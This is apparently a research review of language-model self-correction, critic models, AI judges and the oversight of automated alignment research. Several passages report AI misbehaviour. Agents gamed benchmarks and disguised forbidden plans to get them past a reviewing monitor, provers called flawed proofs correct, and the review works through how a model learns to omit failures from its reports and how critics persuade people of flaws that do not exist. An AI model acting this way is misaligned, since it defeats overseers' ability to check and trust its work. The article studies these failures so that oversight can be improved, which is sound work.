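Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. The wrong options in the multiple-choice common-sense questions often sounded relevant, so asking the models to reconsider may have pushed them towards another option.

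Having several copies of a model critique one another didn't solve the problem either. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% in mathematics with nine responses per question, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%. According to Tayal and colleagues, debate methods still don't consistently beat simpler ones.

### Newer models without special training

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models and got better results. Averaged over the models, revision improved scores on every benchmark. The table shows three of the models on logic puzzles similar to 3-SAT and on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. The repaired column corresponds to $c$ and the spoiled column to $b$.

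| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic | 78.6% | 68% | 0.5% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 39.0% | 11% | 8% | 42.8% |
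| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | 85.1% |

Solutions to logic puzzles are easy to check, so a model should rarely abandon a correct one. Across the BBEH tasks, including those without answer options, revision also tended to help more on tasks that two AI judges had rated easy to check.

The experiment doesn't show that written critiques produced the gains. On the logic puzzles, where revision worked best, the models went straight from the old answer to a new one. They wrote a separate critique only on the reasoning tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Stav and colleagues also didn't test whether sampling more answers and taking a vote would have achieved more with the same computation.

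A gain in accuracy may not reflect good judgement. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5% because it had so few right answers to lose. This looks more like guessing again than finding mistakes.

### Training models to correct themselves

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) reported the first clearly positive results for intrinsic self-correction in mathematics. Before this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of competition problems on the first attempt and 41.4% on the second. On the second attempt, it changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers.

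Training the model to imitate good revisions did little. When Kumar and colleagues used wrong answers paired with right ones as examples, the second attempt was only 1.8 points better than the first. When they added examples in which a right answer stayed right, the model's revisions no longer changed whether an answer was right. Imitation also taught the model to correct mistakes from the training data, which differed from the ones it made after training.

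Their solution, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. In the first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while its first attempts stay close to those of the original model. This keeps the model from learning to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, with a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

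The trained model solved 60.0% of problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers and made only about 2% of its right answers wrong, so most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. With the same total number of attempts, it also did better when some were revisions than when all were independent, which answers one of Huang and colleagues' objections.

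In one example, the model was asked for the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It multiplied the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. In its second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, and correctly reduced the product, 24, to 3. The prompt between the attempts said only that there might be an error, so the model had become better at refining its answers without a written critique.

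Reasoning models already check their work while they answer, and even models without reasoning training can recover from errors that researchers insert into their reasoning, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). A later revision therefore has fewer errors to fix, which may be one reason Gemini 3 Pro gained so little on BBEH.

However, many of these checks achieve nothing, and Wang, Song and colleagues call them superficial reflection. Their gains from training with GPT-4o's ratings suggest that rewarding useful reflection directly can help.

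### Correcting a mistake or giving way

A model that revises after criticism may have found a real mistake or may be deferring to the critic. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ReCrit* using science questions. After the model answered, it received a template message that challenged the answer, asked the model to check it, or agreed with it. The messages contained no information about the question, so the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

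Even Qwen3-Max, a large model, sometimes abandoned correct answers after the message. Its accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 51.2% to 48.8%, as it changed 4.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.0% from right to wrong.

Xu and colleagues trained two smaller models with a reward that depends on both answers:

| First answer | Answer after the message | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
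| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

An ordinary reward for a right final answer gives the same score to a model that corrects a mistake and one that was right from the start. It also gives the same score to a model that was wrong throughout and one that changed a right answer to a wrong one. In a comparison using the 9-billion-parameter model, this reward barely changed the net gain from revision. The table shows averages over three benchmarks, as percentages of all questions.

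| Training | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.9 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| Reward for the change, with more weight on the second answer | 8.1 | 1.7 | 6.4 |
| The same, plus a model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 | 9.0 |

The last row includes a separately trained model that read the candidate answers, reasoned briefly and chose the final one. Xu and colleagues say it was meant to make the output consistent, but it also increased the number of spoiled answers, so it evidently changed some decisions. The row without it is better evidence of the new reward's effect.

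Some of the corrections may still be luck, because a model that switches answers whenever it is challenged will sometimes pick the right one. Mixing the three kinds of message in training makes that habit less effective. The experiment also did not test how well the model uses a critique that names a specific flaw, since none of the messages did.

### Specific critiques and weak critics

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to give instructions that a model can carry out, such as adding a step that applies a condition the answer had ignored. The critic first writes scoring criteria for the particular answer. For each criterion, it then gives a score, a reason and an instruction, and rewrites the answer itself. The new version was better in 73% of cases and worse in about 7%.

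GPT-5 made these judgements, using the same criterion that guided the rewrite. The critic had also learned from GPT-5's scores and rewrites. The result therefore shows that the critic can do well on one criterion when GPT-5 is the judge, but the answer may have become worse in other ways.

Small models trained to critique can help larger models. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, tested small models without such training by having each critique a stronger model's answer, which the stronger model then revised. On 60 competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% on its own, but its critiques raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

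A second pair of models, Phi-4-mini and the larger Phi-4, gained little on hard science questions, where accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On a test of following precise instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Extra attempts alone could not explain this larger gain, since two independent attempts included a right answer only 68.0% of the time.

It is less clear how much the critic's comments contributed, because the study did not have the strong model revise without a critique. Even with the worst critiques, the model scored 68.3% on the instruction test, well above the score of its first answers. Much of the gain may therefore come from being asked to revise.

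On the science questions, bad critiques made answers worse. Jin and colleagues picked critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other answers to the same question. The table shows how often at least one of four final answers was right.

| Critique | At least one right answer in four |
|---|---|
| None | 74.7% |
| Written for each answer | 77.3% |
| Reused, chosen for having repaired an answer | 80.3% |
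| Reused, chosen at random | 72.2% |
| Reused, chosen for having spoiled an answer | 68.2% |

Critiques written for a different answer were slightly harmful on average, so only the further drop from 72.2% to 68.2% is due to choosing misleading critiques. The measure also understates the damage, because a critique that makes one answer wrong doesn't lower the score if any of the other three answers is right.

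Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer without a critique as they would have with a good one. On the instruction test, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller Qwen3 model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% halfway through training, then fell back to 39.3%. The researchers selected good critiques by checking whether the revised answer was correct. This requires known right answers, which people won't have for the tasks where they most need a weak critic to oversee a stronger model.

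### A proof checker that trains a prover

A critic can also improve answers by providing the reward for training. An answer key can't provide this reward for proofs, because what matters is the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to check proofs and used its scores to train a model that writes them.

Experts first scored a sample of proofs written by a model. A rigorous proof received 1, a proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error 0. The checker then listed the problems in each proof and gave its own score. Its reward was higher the closer its score was to the expert's, so it could get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score but listing problems that weren't there.

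To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second checker to judge whether the problems reported by the first checker existed and justified its score. They multiplied the first checker's reward by this judgement. The average quality rating of the first checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for proofs remained as accurate as before. The second checker also produced these quality ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

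The prover started as a copy of the trained checker and learned from the checker's scores. At first, when it had to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even if the checker could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues changed the reward to

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the checker's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the prover gives itself, and $m$ is the quality of its written self-assessment. A prover that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn up to 0.24, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. It earns the full reward of 1 only for a correct proof with an accurate assessment.

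As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers ran the checker many times on each new proof, confirmed the reported flaws with further checks, and used the results to train the next checker. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced the human experts entirely.

The finished prover could also revise its own proofs. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its average score rose as it was allowed more attempts, up to eight. For the hardest contests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90.

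Shao and colleagues don't report how well the system would have done with the same computation but no critiques, so the contest results don't show how much the critiques helped. In each round, DeepSeek trained the checker before the prover, which is relevant to the case for developing critique first, but the aim was a better prover.

### A model's own verdicts as a reward

Stories have no single correct answer to check against. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write them without using an expert or a stronger model as a judge. The model wrote several stories for each prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or character development. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. People wrote the criteria, and the researchers added a new one every 100 training steps, giving it half of the total weight.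 This is discrimination, because the copy gave only preferences.

Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. On one benchmark, training raised the model's win rate against the larger Qwen3-8B from 12% to 40%. On another, the trained model beat the original in 69% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, but in only 59% of those judged by Claude Opus 4.5.

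Motwani and colleagues also derived how the judge's accuracy limits this kind of training. Suppose that two stories differ in quality by $d$ on average, and that the judge picks the better one with probability $q$, however large the difference. Letting the judge choose between them then raises the expected quality by

$$d\,\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $d$ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gain is 0.04. With a perfect judge, the gain would be 0.10. For small training steps, the improvement in the model's stories is proportional to this gain.

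The gain disappears if the stories become equally good or if the judge can no longer tell them apart. If the writer learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, $q$ can fall below one half, and further training makes the stories worse. The frozen judge in this experiment can't improve along with the writer, whereas DeepSeek kept retraining its proof checker.

When Motwani and colleagues used a fixed list of criteria and absolute scores, the reward kept rising but the stories did not consistently improve, and some contained strings of meaningless symbols. When they trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

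## How well models judge research proposals and proofs

Most of the tests so far used code, mathematics or facts, where a test suite or an answer key can show whether a critic was right. Critics would be most needed for overseeing work that takes experts a long time to check and has no agreed answer. AI safety research is often like this, and Leike's plan to automate alignment research assumes that people with AI help can recognise good proposals.

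### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety experiments experienced researchers prefer. They started with 93 proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that might have led to these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of the questions. One proposed measuring whether an AI system can more easily attack the software monitoring it if it can observe details such as response times.

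Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussing two proposals, researchers agreed on the better one only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. According to the transcripts, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from different views on how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal.

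For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the same researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

They estimated how well a human expert would do by comparing the first researcher's answers with the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person. The two sets agreed 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the estimate mixes scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures apply only to proposals that someone considered clearly different in quality. A model could hardly do well by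 this measure on ordinary pairs, because the experts don't agree on them.

### What a score of 60% means

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. The others ranged from about 41% upwards, and none differed clearly from chance. If a model's preferences had nothing to do with the researchers' and the pairs were independent, the standard error of its score would be

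$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} \approx 5.2\%$$

Fable 5 is about 1.9 standard errors above 50%. That would be borderline evidence for a single model, and it is weaker for the best of 19. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would reach 60% would be roughly 40%. The true uncertainty is larger still, because the same proposals appear in many pairs. The evidence is stronger for the gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate, which is about 2.5 times its standard error on the same assumptions. The sample is far too small to rank the models.

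Other results also suggest that Fable 5 was not just guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason longer, and it improved by the same amount in a harder version of the test, where it scored one proposal at a time. It also reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

That last figure implies that Fable 5 was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. The researchers and the models all had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still gave this a lot of weight. Their written justifications suggested that the question had driven 42% of their choices in these 18 pairs, compared with 5% in the others. Removing the question from the prompt improved the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Part of the shortfall therefore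 comes from a misplaced emphasis on following instructions, which may be easier to fix than a lack of research judgement.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probability a model gave to the one it preferred by up to 25 percentage points. When the researchers added examples of human preferences to the prompt, models often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

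Models that do well at other work don't necessarily have this kind of judgement. When Baig and colleagues published their results in August 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on TASTE.

TASTE measures discrimination rather than critique, because it scores a model on which proposal it picks and nobody graded the model's justifications. A model with poor overall preferences might still point out a real flaw that a researcher would want to know about. The answers counted as correct are also only the researchers' opinions. Nobody carried out the 50 projects to see which produced useful results, so a model that predicted success better than the researchers did would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

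A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The commenter also objected that Fable 5 had used little text for its reasoning and could not search the web. With more time and better tools, both the researchers and the model might have judged the proposals differently.

### Agents that could test their ideas

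In the same month, AI agents did very well at a different part of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The behaviours included deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

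Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then measured the result on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

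$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if a method fails to improve any one of the benchmarks. For example, a method that closes 60%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 31%, but it would score 0% if it closed none of the gap on the third. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

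The best methods closed between 26% (giving in to false beliefs) and 96% (exploiting loopholes in a stated goal) of the gap. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the humans. However, the 20% seems to be an average over the human ideas, while the 85% is for the agents' best methods.

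Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them. This mattered more because the scores were combined with a geometric mean, so one low benchmark score could pull down an idea's whole result. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's other abilities. Researchers might have fixed an idea if they had seen which benchmark was lowering its score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead comes from lucky measurements.

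### Why scores made the difference

The agents could try a mediocre idea, see its score half an hour later and move on, so they didn't need to recognise a good idea in advance. This resembles best-of-N sampling, except that a measurement replaces the judge and each attempt can build on the earlier ones.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups scored similarly. This suggests that good taste in choosing a starting point matters little, at least when an attempt takes half an hour, though it would matter much more if each experiment took a month.

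In an earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents also had a score to improve. The score measured how much a method closed the gap to a model trained on correct labels. After 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 out of 1 on a dataset of chats.

Claude Opus 4.8 powered the successful agents in one August study and scored near chance on TASTE in the other. That gap may have little to do with whether models are better at producing safety research than at judging it, because the studies differed in other ways. The agents had many attempts and constant feedback, while the judges saw two proposals and got no feedback. The agent study measured success by benchmark scores, and TASTE measured it by researchers' opinions.

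Models also seem to be weak at generating research ideas when they can't test them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models proposed tasks and methods similar to those in the published work, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the models' proposals below the published work, with the largest gap on chances of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models had not simply found good directions that people had overlooked. The comparison favored the published papers, because people tend to publish projects that worked.

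A fairer test could use the 1,601 methods that the agents in Chen and colleagues' study tried. Each has a written description, and most have a measured score. A researcher could give a model two descriptions for the same problem and ask which method scored higher, and why. This would compare generation and judgement on the same task, and the correct choice wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion. The agents ranked a few candidate methods before each attempt but ran only their first choice, so the experiment doesn't show how good their rankings were.

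### When the score misses the point

A benchmark can replace a judge only if it measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues' monitoring found that an agent had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or disguised forbidden plans to get them past the model that reviewed them. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the researchers point out that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

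*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes similar trouble at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Agents sometimes cheated openly when asked to raise a score, and the scores often didn't measure what the researchers wanted to know. Each run also produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression. A critic that could point to the few changes that mattered would help, even in a project with a numerical goal.

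In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect research that can't be scored well to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They argue that these errors would tend to point in the same direction, because the AI systems doing the research share weights and training data, and human researchers share biases. Ten critics built from the same model as the researcher might all approve a flawed study because they all make the same wrong assumption.

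### Reviewing finished papers

A finished paper gives a reviewer more information than a proposal because it includes results. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested ten models on 300 papers from six disciplines. Three Qwen models and Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 20 to 33 on one of its scales without tools, and 47 to 52 with a structured set of tools, which raised them from an E to a D on the benchmark's grading scheme. Claude Opus 4.8 reached only 34.5 with the tools alone and stayed at an E. Better access to information evidently helps, but it doesn't make these models good judges of papers.

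*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) evaluated papers produced by AI agents, using an automated reviewer called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and a form of peer review that also examined the material behind each paper. The peer review exposed three kinds of failure, and the study concludes that the automated reviewer "cannot be trusted in isolation". A paper can describe an experiment clearly and consistently even if the code did something else, and a critic that reads only the paper is unlikely to notice.

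### Critiquing a proof and checking it mechanically

Mathematical proofs can also take experts a long time to check, but a critique of a proof is often easy to confirm. Suppose someone claims that

$$n^2 + n + 41$$

is a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards, and offers as proof that it works for the first 40 values. A critic can object that the next value, $n = 40$, gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can confirm this, and no difference of opinion about what makes good mathematics will save the proof. By contrast, the objection that a safety technique won't generalise to larger models may be just as correct, but confirming it could take months of experiments.

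This advantage does not make a model's verdict on a proof reliable. The model may accept a convincing argument with a gap in it, or object to a correct but unfamiliar step. DeepSeek needed a second model to confirm the flaws its proof checker reported. People also still check some proofs. When an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported.

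Proof-checking programs such as Lean check each step of a proof against fixed rules rather than estimating whether the argument is probably right, so a persuasive style has no effect on them. A person or an AI model first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language. If Lean accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, barring a fault in the program itself. If Lean rejects the proof, the theorem may still be true, because the writer may only have left out a step.

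Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one that people meant. In the example, someone could write the theorem so that it covers only values of $n$ below 40. Lean would accept a correct proof of that version, since the first 40 values are all prime, even though the original claim is false. A person or a critic model has to compare the formal statement with the original claim and notice the missing cases. This may take a minute for a theorem about whole numbers, but a claim that an AI system is safe has no agreed formal statement to compare it with.

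## Whether developing critique first would reduce risk

Saunders and colleagues recommended improving critique, but they didn't set out a complete argument that this would make AI safer. Such an argument needs five premises:

1. Developers can't safely train AI systems on tasks whose results people can't evaluate.
2. Better critics would help people evaluate those results.
3. Developers can raise a model's critique above what is usual for models that answer equally well.
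4. Doing so would improve oversight more than it would speed up dangerous capabilities.
5. Somebody can make this happen early enough to matter.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubts add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true once the ones before it were granted, the whole argument would have about a one in three chance of holding. If the premise that critics help people is false, developers have wasted their effort, but if critics speed up dangerous capabilities more than they improve oversight, developing them does harm.

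### Where human judgement limits training

McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that RLHF is limited by how well people can judge a model's output. They said language models had already passed the point where typical people could consistently evaluate their answers without help, and that models would keep getting more intelligent while people would not.

Much of today's training doesn't depend on human judgement, though, because answer keys and tests supply the reward in mathematics and programming. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives three requirements for a checker that could replace people. Its approval has to track the truth, checking has to take far less work than producing an answer, and a model trained against it must not be able to earn rewards systematically for false claims. Such checkers exist only where there are formal rules, as in proofs, program execution and games. Elsewhere,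 developers rely on human raters, reward models and AI judges, and under strong enough training pressure a model can learn to earn rewards from any of these for false claims.

Even a judge that nobody is trying to exploit can waste a lot of effort. Suppose that the quality of answers follows a bell curve and that the judge's scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. Best-of-N then raises quality by

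$$\rho \, m_N$$

standard deviations, where $m_N$ is how far the best of N answers lies above the average. With a correlation of 0.5, choosing from 16 answers gives a gain of 0.88. A perfect judge gets more than that (1.03) from only four answers. In this simple model, more search always helps. In real training it can do damage, as Gao and colleagues showed in 2023. When they optimised a model against a fixed reward model, the reward kept rising while true quality peaked and then fell.

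Better evaluation would not remove every danger. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning is more likely to give a model subversive goals than are methods that put no direct pressure on its planning. A person with an excellent critic can reject a bad answer and still not know why the model gave it.

### When a critic can't defend the better answer

Saunders and colleagues describe, in an appendix they call "highly speculative", how weak critique could make training produce misleading answers. They imagine a task on which people can recognise the truth only with the help of critiques. The model can write good answers, but it can't always explain what is wrong with worse ones. When it can't, people have no reason to rate the worse answers lower, so training doesn't discourage them.

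Training can even favour the worse answers. Suppose that an answer earns 1 if people accept no objection to it and 0 otherwise. If people accept an objection to a share $d$ of bad answers and a share $f$ of good ones, the average advantage of a good answer is

$$(1-f) - (1-d) = d - f$$

For example, suppose a model has to report on an experiment in which two of ten runs failed. An honest report mentions the failures, and reviewers mark it down for this 20% of the time. A misleading report leaves them out, and the critic notices only 10% of the time. The honest report earns an average reward of 0.8 and the misleading one 0.9, so the model learns to leave out failures. If the critic noticed the omission 60% of the time, the misleading report would earn only 0.4.

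A high average catch rate isn't enough to prevent this, because training steers a model towards the errors its critic misses. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of error, and a critic catches 95% of errors of each of the first nine kinds but only 5% of the tenth. It catches 86% of errors overall. As the model learns to avoid the first nine kinds, the tenth makes up a growing share of the remaining errors, and the critic's overall catch rate falls towards 5%.

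Saunders and colleagues conclude that developers should train the critic until C is at least as high as G. Here, G is the quality the model could reach if developers could train it on the truth. That may be well above the quality of its current answers.

A positive GC gap in a best-of-N test doesn't show that developers have achieved this. In that test, C falls below G only if people who use the critiques choose worse than they would at random. Letting people choose from more answers is a harder test because it gives them more chances to pick a bad one. On the 2022 summaries, using critiques to choose from four answers consistently worked better than choosing from two. Choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four, but the results were noisy.

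A more ambitious goal is to close the CD gap, so that a model can explain to people what is wrong with every poor answer. Saunders and colleagues think this could be a substantial step towards solving technical alignment. But they don't expect developers to know G or D on difficult tasks, since nobody can supply the correct answers, so developers would have to keep improving critique without knowing how much is enough.

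The argument therefore supports keeping models at least as good at critique as they are at generation. Making them better at critique would add a safety margin, which is worth having when nobody can measure how far critique falls short of generation on the tasks that matter most.

### Shared blind spots and persuasive critics

A critic can't help people notice a flaw that it also overlooks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as models get more capable, even after adjusting for their higher accuracy.

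Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they provide as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

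independent judges. By this formula, the three models were worth only 1.4 judges.

The same overlap would weaken a team of critics. If two critics each miss 8% of flaws independently, both miss 0.6% of flaws. With a correlation of 0.56 between their misses, both miss 4.8%, so adding the second critic removes less than half of the first critic's misses.

Adding weaker but different models can improve a panel of judges. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on a general test and from 67.3% to 71.3% on comparisons about safety. But the three models from different companies scored 93.3% on the general test without any other models, so variety doesn't always make up for a lack of skill. These judges gave only verdicts. Agreement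 may matter less for critics, since one critic that identifies a real flaw is enough if a person can confirm it.

A critic may also learn to persuade people of flaws that don't exist. If its reward depends on whether people accept its objections, a convincing false objection gets the same reward as a true one. DeepSeek's second checker and OpenAI's planted bugs both reduce this incentive by making the reward depend on whether the flaw exists. Neither removes it completely, because a model or a person still has to judge whether the critique describes a real flaw.

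Even a model that isn't trying to persuade anyone can make people less careful. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared how well people and a model that could search the web judged the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. The model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences (out of 1,918) where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the human votes for those sentences and the model's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

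Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help with the difficult sentences. People relied too much on the model when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. This suggests that a critic should point to evidence, such as a failing test or a contradicting passage, and let the reader draw the conclusion.

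As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed a conclusion made them less accurate. *Confirmation bias* likewise reports that people are difficult to help when they know that an AI system is usually, but not always, right. In a talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that developers were starting to rely on it as proof that their code was safe. Better critics could make this worse, because people have less reason to stay alert when the critic is rarely wrong.

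### How much critics would speed up generation

In the training experiments, verification training made small models better at judging answers than at generating them, but it gave a larger model hardly any such lead. Even if developers can create this lead, they can use the better critic to build a stronger generator.

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek worked to keep their proof checker ahead of the prover, because the prover would otherwise have had little left to learn from it. *$V_1$* (2026) trained models both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. These models wrote better first attempts at new programs than models trained only to write, even without using comparisons to select an answer.

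The benefit to generation may also grow with model size. Motwani and colleagues trained models to write stories, using the models' own preferences as the reward. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its original version in 54.6% of comparisons, while the largest, with 14 billion, beat its original version in 75.2%.

OpenAI faced a similar objection in 2023, when it announced a plan to build an automated alignment researcher with roughly human-level ability. *An attempt to steelman OpenAI’s alignment plan* quotes the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reply that such a system would also be a human-level capabilities researcher. A critic is narrower, since it doesn't have to plan or carry out research. But a critic that finds mistakes in machine-learning experiments would be just as useful to a team trying to make models more capable.

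One reply is that critics may become useful for oversight before they are good enough to train a generator. A human reviewer can discard false alarms, so a critic may be worth reading even if only about half of its objections are correct. In automated training, nobody discards the false alarms, and the generator can learn to exploit any mistake the critic makes regularly. The 2022 experiments fit this idea, since critiques clearly helped people review summaries but helped the model no more than extra attempts did.

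Later results are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues tested small critics that seemed to help stronger models, so critics may also need little skill to start improving generators.

Another reply is that a company could use a critic only for review and keep its findings out of the generator's training. Trębacz and colleagues already train OpenAI's code reviewer separately from the automatic checks that reward the code generator, because a generator that learned to please the reviewer might write overly cautious or stylised code that is harder to review. The separation doesn't prevent spillover, because the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Corrected programs may also end up in the training data of later models. And a company that kept its critic out of training would be giving up an easy way to improve its product.

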